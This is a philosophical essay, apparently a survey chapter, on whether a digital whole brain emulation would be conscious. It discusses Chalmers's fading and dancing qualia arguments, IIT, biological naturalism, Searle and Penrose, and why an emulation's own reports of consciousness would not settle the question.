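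If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip could end a rich inner life, and swapping the neuron back would restore it. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and experimenters could repeat the test inside the neuron until the change depended on a few molecules. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Some physical systems respond dramatically to tiny changes, but their quantities still pass through intermediate values, so by analogy experience would fade rather than vanish suddenly.

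Mogensen is less troubled than Chalmers by the idea of experience switching on and off. Some researchers think that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them, and we would not expect to notice the gaps because we would have no experience during them. This weakens one of Chalmers's reasons for rejecting sudden disappearance, but it does not explain why one particular neuron should be the threshold.

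If experience faded instead, the half-silicon subject, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see a tepid pink where the original person saw bright red, and shades that the original could tell apart would look the same to him. But he would still talk about vivid uniforms and subtle shades, and complain about noise he could barely hear. If judgements also depend on functional organisation, he would believe what he says, and so would be wrong about nearly everything he experiences despite being conscious, rational and attentive.

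Chalmers argues that this conflicts with what we know about conscious beings, who can generally judge their own experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational, though he does not claim that it is a contradiction. In familiar kinds of fading, such as falling asleep, people's ability to function fades along with their experience, and they do not insist that they are wide awake. The argument depends on Joe rather than Robot because if Robot has no experience at all, there is arguably nobody there to be mistaken.

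### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

The argument requires artificial parts that can replace neurons, but Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that engineers could make them. Neurons do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Nitric oxide and other substances affect them by spreading through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse, and non-neuronal cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. A neuron's activity also changes how it responds later, so a replacement would have to change in the same way. Cao argues that the brain's metabolism and information processing are so closely intertwined that few other materials could perform the same functions.

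Chalmers had anticipated objections of this kind. If other cells matter, he says, they are part of the functional organisation, and engineers would have to replace them too. If silicon cannot do what neurons do, no silicon isomorph is possible, and the principle of organisational invariance does not apply to silicon. Cao accepts that the principle could still be true, but if no artificial system could ever share a brain's functional organisation, the principle would give little reason to expect an emulation to be conscious.

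A chip in a living brain has to respond to real chemicals, whereas an emulation can represent nitric oxide as numbers. The difficulty for an emulation is the computing power this could require. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes massive computation, and that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available. Whether an emulation would need that much detail again depends on scale separation.

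### Whether anyone could be that mistaken

John Searle accepted that experience might fade but thought the subject would notice. He imagines a patient whose brain is gradually being replaced with silicon. The patient realises he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that the patient's new belief and his horror would have to correspond to something happening in his brain. But the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle is surely not suggesting that the silicon supports the new thoughts. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks beliefs depend on processes in the brain.

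Real neurological patients are a more serious problem, since people with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients form beliefs abnormally, while Joe reasons as well as anyone. According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that Joe has a pathology too, because his introspection gives completely wrong results. Chalmers says that Joe's introspection works normally because his functional organisation is normal. But part of what Chalmers is trying to prove is that a normal organisation is enough for a normal relation to one's own experience. Mogensen thinks the argument is vulnerable here, though he would not be surprised if someone repaired it.

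Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that the argument is meant for people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious, and they cannot already trust Robot when it says that it is. If they did, they would not need the argument. But some systems in the series differ from Robot by only a few neurons and say exactly the same things, so anyone who distrusts Robot should distrust them too. It is unclear how far back along the series that distrust should go, and it might extend all the way to Joe.

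He also gives a simple model of how Joe could be mistaken. Suppose that introspection works by one part of the brain checking a signal from the visual area to detect an experience of red. If chips have replaced the visual area and the experience has gone, the chips still send the signal that the neurons would have sent. The part that checks the signal works as it always did, so it reports an experience that is not there. Schwitzgebel doubts that introspection is this simple, but the model shows why we might expect Joe to be wrong.

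A supporter of Chalmers could reply that his generalisation is about conscious, rational beings, so Joe's false reports would count against it but those of an unconscious Robot would not. But our evidence for the generalisation comes from creatures with entirely biological brains, so someone who doubts that silicon can support experience has little reason to extend it to a half-silicon brain. I think this is the most damaging objection, because the case against fading depends on that generalisation.

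The argument still shows that anyone who denies Robot's consciousness must accept a complicated relation between experience and judgement, and Schwitzgebel grants that treating all the systems alike would be more elegant. He is also sympathetic to the conclusion because many intelligent species with very different bodies probably exist, and it would be surprising if humans were among the lucky few made of the right material for consciousness.

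### A possibility between fading and vanishing

Mogensen challenges the claim that experience must either fade or suddenly vanish. "Brain activity" is a vague term, and once silicon has replaced a good part of Joe's brain, there may be no fact about whether what goes on in it is still brain activity. If the experience of watching the game simply is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, there may also be no fact about whether Joe is having that experience. As the replacement continues, it becomes less and less true that he has the original vivid experience, until it is definitely false, but he never has a faint experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

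Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it will be unclear whether the statue is still bronze, but it will always be a statue of Aristotle.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary, even if nobody can know where it is. On their view, experience would disappear at a definite step, and Mogensen offers a second comparison to make this seem less strange. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, experience might keep representing the uniforms as bright red while whatever carries the experience degrades.

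Both responses have drawbacks. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that there could be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary is also hard to believe in, because life evolved gradually from single cells to human beings. He must also explain what happens if surgeons replace all the visual neurons before any others. We might expect Joe to keep hearing the crowd but see nothing, without noticing the change, which would raise Chalmers's problem again. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic, so that the activity underlying hearing is conscious only as part of the whole pattern. In the working-paper version of *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) calls the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his response.

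Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe's experience is exactly like the original's but that there is less of it, in the way that there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen says this doesn't settle what happens at the end of the series. Either the experience keeps its character all the way, and Robot is conscious, or it keeps its character until the last step and then disappears, which is again sudden disappearance.

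### The dancing qualia argument

Even if the fading qualia argument works, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where the original person saw red. The systems in between could have intermediate colour experiences, and none of them would be wrong about how vivid or varied its experience was. Chalmers therefore uses a different argument against inverted qualia.

Suppose again that the person sees red and the silicon isomorph sees blue, and compare the series at intervals of 10 per cent. Ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring systems must differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Call them Alice and Bill. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has chips in one small region where Alice has neurons. To keep things simple, suppose she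 sees red and he sees blue.

Surgeons now put a copy of Bill's chip circuit in Alice's head, along with a switch that connects either the chips or her own neurons to the rest of her brain. When the neurons are connected, she sees a red apple on her desk. When the chips are connected, she is just like Bill except for idle neural tissue, so she should see a blue one. If someone keeps flipping the switch, the colour she sees will "dance" between red and blue. But both circuits affect the rest of her brain in the same way, so she notices nothing, even if she is looking straight at the apple.

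Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that someone could miss such a large change while paying attention. He adds that if this were possible, we would have to wonder whether our own experiences were constantly changing without our noticing, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing while their functions stay much the same. He allows that very slight differences and changes at the edge of vision might go unnoticed, and that surgeons could not use a circuit that ran much faster or slower than the original.

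In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing qualia argument more powerful than the fading qualia argument, and he thought it also worked against the possibility of absent qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since come to consider fading qualia the stronger argument.

The argument still depends on introspection being reliable in a very unusual situation. Schwitzgebel (2010) had already argued in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection could easily miss a real difference. In his later post, he compares the case to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. Unsurprisingly, even someone with excellent eyesight would think the tree was green. Alice's introspection may be in the same position, since the chips send the rest of her brain the same signals her neurons would have sent.

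Chalmers says that scientists could in principle carry out the experiment, and that a subject's report of a constant shade of red would be evidence that is hard to dispute. I don't think the report would be evidence either way, because Alice would say the same thing whether or not the colour had changed. In *Mind Uploading*, he later predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He may be right about what people will believe, but the friends and relatives would behave the same way on all three hypotheses, so I don't think their behaviour would be evidence either.

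### A law of nature, not a law of logic

Chalmers argues that, as a law of nature, any system in our world with the right functional organisation has the corresponding experiences. He does not claim that experience follows logically from that organisation. He thinks that Joe's situation is conceivable, and his argument starts from the observed fact that human beings are conscious. His position, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, is weaker than the view that being in pain is just having a state with a certain causal role, and it is compatible with some forms of dualism.

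The weaker claim is enough for the argument about emulation. Any emulation would exist in this world, so it does not matter whether a similar machine would lack experience in a world with different laws.

### From replacement parts to software

The replacement argument starts with a living person and ends with a robot that has one chip for each neuron. Whole brain emulation, at least with present scanning methods, produces a computer program from a dead brain. Chalmers therefore needs the further premise that a computer running the program has the same functional organisation as the brain and does not merely contain a description of it.

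In his paper on uploading, Chalmers distinguishes properties that depend only on causal organisation, such as being a computer, from those that don't, such as being wet. This is why a simulated computer is a computer but a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. If consciousness depends only on causal organisation, then a good enough simulation of a conscious brain should be conscious.

This follows only if the simulation has the brain's causal organisation. In a brain, neurons act on one another through physical connections. In a conventional computer, the numbers representing two neurons sit in memory until a processor reads one and uses it to change the other. In the unpublished draft *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides attributes to Chalmers the more general claim that the right kind of computation is enough for a mind. An argument about chips wired together like neurons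 is not enough to support that claim.

Chalmers tries to provide it by continuing the series. He imagines tiny clerks replacing the neurons, each doing the job of one. The clerks then take over one another's work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does everything. Chalmers argues that the system would still be conscious if it kept the original causal organisation, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper". He does not think the clerk would have the system's experiences.

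A critic could say that the organisation disappeared while the clerks were combining their work. Joe's case would then be less of a problem for the critic, since Chalmers found Joe's mistake implausible partly because his organisation was intact. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware, would also reject the step from a brain to an ordinary computer.

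Chalmers's later paper describes a form of gradual replacement that leads more directly to software. A tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the head. By the end, the computer may be doing all the processing. Each neuron no longer needs its own chip, but this doesn't answer the critic, because once two neighbouring neurons are both running on the computer, they affect each other only through its processor and memory.

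A scanned emulation also has a different history from one that gradually took over from a living brain, but that seems less important. Two computers running the same program in the same state differ only in how they came to do so. Chalmers finds it implausible that the distant past could affect present experience except through its effects on present physical structure. A scan may miss the brain's activity at the moment of preservation, but the emulation can start in a different state as long as it enters one in which such a brain would be conscious.

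Accuracy is a bigger concern, because Chalmers discusses a perfect upload, while Sandberg and Bostrom would accept a model whose errors were smaller than the brain's own noise. The principle of organisational invariance does not strictly cover such a model. Supporters of the principle could say that small errors don't matter, because brains remain conscious despite their noise. But Chalmers also chooses the level of detail by asking what is needed to determine a system's behaviour, so his standard, like Sandberg and Bostrom's, could leave out something that affects only experience.

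## Arguments that a digital emulation would lack consciousness

Some critics think an emulation could behave like a person without feeling anything, but they disagree about what it would lack. John Searle thought it would lack the brain's physical power to produce a mind. Supporters of integrated information theory think it would lack the right pattern of cause and effect in its hardware. Biological naturalists think it would have to be alive, and Roger Penrose thinks consciousness involves a physical process that no computer can calculate. Some of these critics would accept that an emulation on different hardware could be conscious, while others would rule out anything made of chips.

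### The storm and the Chinese room

Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulation of a brain would not produce a mind, just as a simulation of a rainstorm does not leave anyone drenched. He thought that brains produce minds through physical processes, and that a program representing a brain describes those processes without having their effects.

His best-known argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

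1. A computer runs a program by manipulating symbols according to their form, whatever they mean.
2. The man in the room does the same, and he understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.
4. An emulation is a program, so running one is not enough for a mind.

The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. But a person can contain a process without sharing its mental states. Chalmers likewise distinguishes the clerk who does the work of a whole brain on paper from the process the clerk carries out.

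Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to an emulation. He replaced the rulebook with a network of water pipes with one valve for each synapse, and had the man open and close the valves. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the firing and not the brain's power to cause mental states. The man's ignorance proves little, since no single neuron understands Chinese either. The two sides disagree about whether the pipes as a whole understand it.

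In Ned Block's 1978 "population of China" thought experiment, about a billion people carry two-way radios that link them to one another and to an artificial body. Each follows a few simple instructions, and together they make the body behave like a person for an hour. Block thought the whole system would feel nothing. One objection, which Chalmers also raises, is that neurons seem just as unlikely to produce experience. Block's answer was that we each know from our own case that brains do produce it, strange as that is, whereas nobody has such evidence about a network of radios. Nobody has first-hand evidence about emulations either, except perhaps the emulations themselves, which is a good reason to doubt that they would be conscious but not to deny it.

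### Wetness or calculation

In *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014), Massimo Pigliucci disputes Chalmers's claims about uploading. Chalmers contrasts a simulated rainstorm, which is not wet, with a simulated computer, which does calculate. This contrast does not settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like calculation.

Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that simulating a process does not always reproduce it. A computer model of a rainstorm contains no water, and a model of digestion breaks down no food, so neither is the real thing. But a program that simulates an adding machine really adds, because adding is a computation. A simulated brain is therefore guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness. Some people reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person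 standing in it. Seth rejects this because it assumes that a simulated person can feel something.

Ordinary evidence doesn't settle whether consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry or on how it processes information. Anaesthetics abolish consciousness by chemical means, but they also change how neurons fire, and therefore how the brain processes information, so their effect is consistent with either view. Anyone can touch a computer that is simulating rain and find it dry, but there is no comparable independent check for whether an emulation has experiences.

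Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a careful reply to the storm comparison. They accept that describing something as a computation isn't enough to make it conscious. With clever labelling, an observer could match the changing states of a bucket of water to the states of a brain, and nobody thinks this makes the bucket conscious. They therefore require the states to be the system's own, meaning that each must make a real difference to what the system does when someone disturbs it.

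In earlier work they had defined a system's functional states by its future behaviour. Let b(x, w) be the output of a system that starts in state x and then receives the sequence of inputs w. Two states x and y count as the same if

b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every possible w.

By this definition, two systems with the same complete input–output behaviour have the same functional structure. A lookup table that stored a brain's response to every possible history of inputs would therefore have the same functional structure as the brain. Kanai and Ma now think the definition leaves out internal differences that probably matter to consciousness. Their new definition also covers the internal effects of interfering with a system's parts, such as how disturbing a loop in the visual system changes later perception.

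They conclude that if consciousness depends on this internal organisation, anything that physically has the organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that present computers have it. They say that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the structure it lacks. This demand is reasonable, but a critic can still meet it by naming a missing material, as someone could by saying that simulated rain lacks water.

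If consciousness is like calculation, which a simulation can perform, an emulation must reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as its outputs. Engineers could test this by disturbing a simulated neuron and comparing the effects with those in living tissue. If consciousness is like wetness, which a simulation cannot produce, adding detail to the software will not help. Engineers would instead need a machine with the brain's physical power to produce consciousness. Searle thought such a machine might be built from other materials.

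### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), devised by Giulio Tononi, gives the most precise account of what a simulation lacks. Supporters of IIT begin with features of experience, such as its unity, and work out what a physical system would need to have them. For example, a person who sees a red apple has a single experience of something red and round, rather than separate experiences of red and roundness. Supporters therefore look for systems whose parts also form a unity.

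To test whether a system forms a unity, proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) divide its parts into two groups, imagine cutting the signals that run one way between the groups, and calculate how much this changes what the parts can cause in one another. If some cut changes nothing, the system is only a collection of smaller things, and its integrated information, written φ, is zero. In a circuit where signals only travel forwards, φ is always zero, because there are no return signals to cut. If the system forms a unity, IIT identifies its experience with the full pattern of causes and effects among its parts. A second quantity, written with a capital Φ, measures how rich that pattern is.

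*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) includes an example with three small circuits that all count coins. The first two each form a single whole with a φ of 2 ibits, the theory's unit of measurement. But the first has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the second only 3.64, because their parts affect one another in different ways. In the third circuit, one part sends signals to the other two and gets none back, so the circuit's φ is zero and it breaks up into two minor fragments. All three circuits do the same job, but according to IIT, only the first two each exist as a single subject.

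Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, extend this reasoning to a computer. They compare a system of four logic gates, simple switches that turn on or off depending on the signals they receive, with a basic stored-program computer made of 117 gates. The computer is programmed to do everything the four gates do. As *Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains, the four gates form one integrated whole, but the computer's φ is zero. Parts of the computer have some integration, but it would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

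One argument that a digital emulation would lack consciousness rests on the premises that experience is the cause-and-effect structure of a physical thing, that this structure in a computer depends on the circuits and not on the program, and that the circuits do not form a large integrated whole. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) explain the last premise by noting that each element in a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others. They suspect that a computer would divide into many tiny systems, each with very little integration. On this view, running a perfect simulation of a human brain would not make the computer more integrated, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer.

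Findlay and colleagues have shown what integrated information theory (IIT) implies about a computer with 117 gates, but this isn't evidence that IIT is true. Extending the result to a machine large enough to emulate a human brain is also an extrapolation, and they say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in our brains without having our experience.

IIT is more favourable to *neuromorphic hardware*, chips whose physical layout imitates that of nervous tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense that we are. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, calls IIT potentially even more liberal about machines than its main rivals, because engineers could design highly integrated ones. But if a chip described as neuromorphic uses one circuit to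 simulate a thousand neurons in turn, it lacks the physical connections between those neurons, just as an ordinary processor does. To satisfy IIT, a chip would probably need a separate physical part for each neuron, with physical feedback between the parts.

Suppose Ben's emulation runs on suitable hardware until noon, when engineers move it to an ordinary server in the middle of a sentence. According to IIT, his experience ends at noon, which is odd because he finishes the sentence and, if asked, says that nothing has changed. Anyone who found it incredible that Alice could fail to notice her apple changing colour will find this incredible too.

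### Can anyone test the theory?

The main criticism of IIT starts from cases in which replacing a system's mechanisms would make it unconscious without changing its outward responses. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, which defends the theory, critics argue that if such cases are possible, those mechanisms cannot be necessary to explain the data about consciousness, because the data consist of responses.

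*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits that operate an electronic tollbooth. Each has three bits of memory and passes through eight internal states. One uses feedback. The other represents the same eight states with different binary labels, which allows signals to travel in only one direction and guarantees that its Φ is zero. The states of the two circuits correspond one to one and occur in the same order.

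This is a harder case for IIT than a lookup table, because the circuits also match internally. Each emulates the other by the roadmap's strict definition, which allows one-to-one relabelling. So if IIT is right, two systems can be perfect emulations of each other even though only one is conscious. No test of their behaviour, or of the order of their functional states, could show which one is conscious.

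*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and that the replacement system would have no experience to check. This is a fair defence of using human reports to test IIT on humans, but it is less helpful with an emulation, which would claim to have made the same check. IIT's conclusion that an emulation would lack consciousness depends on extending a theory supported by evidence from brains to machines whose reports, according to the theory, are worthless as evidence. The conclusion could be correct, but no report from an emulation could ever count against it.

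### Life and experience

IIT ties consciousness to something that is neither computational nor distinctively biological, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes. *Biological naturalists* think that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all living things are. Seth is now the best-known defender of this view. Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for a slightly different view, that conscious states are higher-level features of the brain's biology.

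Software can run on many machines because engineers design computers to keep the program separate from the electronics. Seth doubts that evolution did the same for brains. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the same spike may both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. Something similar happened when the researcher Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure computer chips. Some configurations depended on how close components were to the power supply, and others worked only at a certain room temperature.

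Seth also appeals to *mortal computation*, an idea Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any particular machine. But it needs constant error correction to keep its 1s and 0s intact, and this takes energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way, so any computation they perform may be inseparable from the tissue that performs it.

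These are good reasons to think that brains do not run portable software, but they don't rule out writing software that models a brain. A programmer who knew enough about one of Thompson's chips could simulate it, including its temperature and power supply. The simulation would be slow and need a lot of computing power, and Seth adds that it might not be exact. He also points out that it would perform different computations from the original, which may or may not matter for consciousness.

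The positive part of his case is more ambitious:

1. Perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and the brain corrects the guess when its predictions fail.
2. Some of these guesses are about the body and help to keep it within safe limits. Emotions and moods may be guesses of this kind.
3. Staying alive is also the business of every cell, which continually rebuilds its own materials and boundary.
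4. According to the free energy principle, perception and self-maintenance both minimise a quantity called free energy, which in practice comes to roughly the error in a system's predictions about its own sensory signals.
5. So experience is probably continuous with metabolism, and a machine that does not maintain itself would lack its basis.

On this view, an emulation could model metabolism and still lack consciousness. When Ben's emulation is hungry, a number representing his blood sugar falls, but the computer does not burn sugar or repair itself.

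Several commentators find Seth's conclusion more convincing than his argument for it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts that biology matters but doubts that living things aim above all to avoid surprise. A male funnel-web spider would have a very predictable life if he stayed in his den, but he has to go out into danger to find a mate. A coral releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and never learns whether fertilisation followed. Good timing helps it to reproduce but doesn't change what it senses afterwards. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the fourth step of Seth's argument can't support what Seth rests on it, and biological naturalists need another explanation of why life matters to experience.

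In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner thinks that a balanced science of AI consciousness needs biological naturalism, but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to surprising abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

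Seth concedes that his case is "not watertight". He also notes that every known conscious system is alive. This observation makes biological naturalism worth taking seriously, but it does not show that consciousness depends on life. Every known chess player was also alive until the twentieth century, and computers now play chess.

If Seth is right, brain-like chips would not be enough for consciousness. The machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though he does not insist that it be carbon-based. A robot that had to find its own energy and protect its own structure would come closer than a server, but he says it would still not produce its own parts as a cell does. Synthetic biology may be a better route than software, but the result would be more like a new living thing than an emulation of a brain.

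### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, applies a biological view to whole brain emulation. He argues mainly against the idea that a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, would be enough to reproduce a mind.

Block compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. According to *higher-order thought* theory, a state becomes conscious when the person has another mental state about it. According to *global workspace* theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so both allow that an emulation could be conscious. Block defends the third, biological theory, which holds that consciousness comes from the particular way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. On this theory, a machine without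 that biology would have no experience.

One of Block's arguments for the biological theory draws on a 1960 experiment. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. When a cue afterwards indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four letters in total. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve letters but could access only a few, and therefore that consciousness includes more than the global workspace makes available.

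Psychologists and philosophers still dispute this interpretation. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that experience depends on cells or chemistry. The unreported letters must have left some trace in the visual system, and an emulation would reproduce that trace. The experiment may count against global workspace theory, but it doesn't count against a more detailed kind of functionalism.

Mandelbaum's own evidence concerns *neuromodulators*, substances such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. They can silence a whole circuit or alter its rhythm, and a wiring diagram does not show them. In a roundworm, they can influence every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the brain's wiring. He concludes that anyone who wants to explain the whole mind must either accept the biological theory or become a "subneural functionalist",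 someone who thinks the important causal roles are below the level of the neuron.

This is a strong argument against uploading a connectome alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom proposed including more detail. Level 5 on their scale, which is within the range that most participants in the 2007 workshop thought necessary, includes the state of neuromodulation. Mandelbaum's better point against them is that each more detailed level takes more work, because engineers have more to measure.

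He also argues that an upload without feelings might do nothing, because desire seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a mind without desires would have no reason to work or even to think. This argument too applies best to a bare connectome. An emulation that reached level 5 on the roadmap's success scale would act much as the original did, because it would have states that moved it as Ben's desires moved him. Even if it felt nothing and a philosopher refused to call those states desires, they would still lead it to ask someone to dig up the tulips.

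Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a live possibility, and he calls it extremely underspecified. This is awkward for engineers, because the theory implies that they need the right biology but doesn't specify which parts of it are essential.

### Processes that no computer can calculate

In 1989, Penrose published an objection based on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true. If so, their understanding does not follow any such set of rules, and no computer can reproduce it. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that this understanding comes from a quantum process inside neurons, governed by physics that nobody has yet worked out.

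The standard reply is that a mathematician can see Gödel's statement is true only if she knows the rules are consistent. Rules that fully described her own thinking would be so complicated that she might have no way to tell whether they were consistent. Her thinking might not even be consistent, since mathematicians make mistakes.

Seth mentions two aspects of the brain that digital computation cannot capture exactly, its electromagnetic fields and the precise timing of its events. The fields vary continuously, and a digital computer can only approximate a continuous quantity. A computation is defined by the order of its steps, so an emulation that ran at a tenth of normal speed would perform the same computation even though its timing differed from the brain's. Some researchers think the brain's electromagnetic field is itself the physical basis of consciousness. An ordinary computer could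 calculate the strength of that field at every point without producing the field.

The roadmap responds that uncomputable processes are a problem only if they affect behaviour. If such a process does affect behaviour, the emulation will go wrong in ways that people could in principle notice. Penrose's claim is an example, since an emulated mathematician would lack an ability that the original had. If the process does not affect behaviour, the emulation will do everything that the original might have done, including saying that it is conscious, whether or not the missing process was what made the original conscious. The roadmap's assumption therefore supports the conclusion that the emulation would behave like the original, but not that it would be conscious.

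A defender of the roadmap could answer that this second case is very strange. If a process produced pain but had no effect on behaviour, it would not affect what people said about their pain, and their complaints would be true only by luck. A critic could reply that the process might affect behaviour in the brain by making Ben say that his tooth hurts, while the emulation would say so because of a different cause, a calculation that gives nearly the same results.

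For "quantum mind" theories, the roadmap's fallback is to simulate every particle in the brain. This may be enough for theories that rely on known quantum mechanics, which a computer can calculate given enough time. It would not be enough for Penrose's theory, because the physics it proposes would be uncomputable at any level of detail. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom add that quantum mechanics may also limit what a scan could record.

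The hardware needed would depend on which physical process consciousness requires. If it is a continuous field, analogue or neuromorphic hardware might reproduce it. If it is quantum computation, a quantum computer might be enough. If Penrose is right, engineers would have to build a device that uses physics nobody yet understands.

### The same emulation on two machines

Suppose engineers run the same accurate emulation on both a conventional computer and brain-like hardware with a separate physical part for each neuron and physical connections between those parts.

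| View | On a conventional computer | On brain-like hardware | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, including global workspace and higher-order theories | Conscious, if the running program has the right organisation | Conscious | Experience goes with what the states do, whatever they are made of |
| Searle | Not conscious | Conscious only if the hardware shares the brain's power to cause a mind | Running a program is never enough by itself |
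| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole | Conscious, if its physical connections form an integrated whole | Experience is a cause-and-effect structure in the hardware |
| Mortal computation | Uncertain | Possibly conscious | The relevant computation may be inseparable from certain kinds of hardware |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless the machine is also alive in a relevant sense | Experience depends on the way living things maintain themselves |
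| Block's biological theory | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless it has the right biology | Experience depends on the brain's electrical and chemical machinery |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Not conscious | Conscious only if it produces the right kind of field | A calculated field is not a physical field |
| Penrose | Not conscious, and unable to match human mathematical insight | The same, unless the hardware contains the uncomputable process | Understanding depends on physics that no computer can calculate |

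## What tests of a running emulation could and could not show

Searle, Block and the functionalists disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious, but all of them can accept that it might talk and act just like the original person. This limits what anyone could learn by building one. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to test ideas about mind and identity, and they thought that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. This seems right for some mental states. If Ben's emulation remembers where he planted the tulips and plans to move them, anyone who defines remembering and planning by their functions should agree that both can occur in a computer.

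Experience is harder to test, because an observation supports one view over another only if the first view made it more likely. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent probability to the view that an emulation would behave like the original and be conscious, 30 per cent to the view that it would behave like the original and feel nothing, and 20 per cent to a view like Penrose's, that it would noticeably fail. If engineers then build an emulation that behaves just like the original, they rule out the third view, and the other two rise in proportion, to 62.5 per cent (50/80) and 37.5 per cent (30/80).

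Apparent success would therefore make consciousness more probable, but only by eliminating views that predicted failure. It would be persuasive evidence against Penrose's view but no evidence against Searle's, so the odds between the two surviving views would stay at 5 to 3.

### The problem of copied reports

The obvious way to find out whether Ann's emulation is conscious is to ask it. Unfortunately, a faithful emulation will give Ann's answer either way:

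1. Ann says that she is conscious, and her saying so has causes in her brain, where some neurons fire because others did.
2. A faithful emulation reproduces those causes. That is what makes it an emulation.
3. So when someone asks the emulation whether it is conscious, it says yes.
4. If software can support experience, the answer is true. If software cannot, the same calculations still produce the same answer.
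5. So the answer is not evidence for either view.

The same goes for Ann's other apparent signs of consciousness, such as wincing, describing a headache in a new way or wondering how a brain could feel anything. An emulation that denied being conscious would suggest only that the engineers had made a mistake. Making the emulation more accurate wouldn't help show whether it was conscious, because its reports would only match Ann's more closely.

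In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) explain why other people's reports of consciousness differ from an artificial system's. Neuroscientists could in principle explain a woman's claim to be conscious entirely by what happened in her brain. That wouldn't compete with the explanation that she is conscious, because the same brain processes presumably give rise to her consciousness. But a mechanical explanation of an artificial system's words might compete with the explanation that it is conscious, and people who doubt that it is conscious will think it does.

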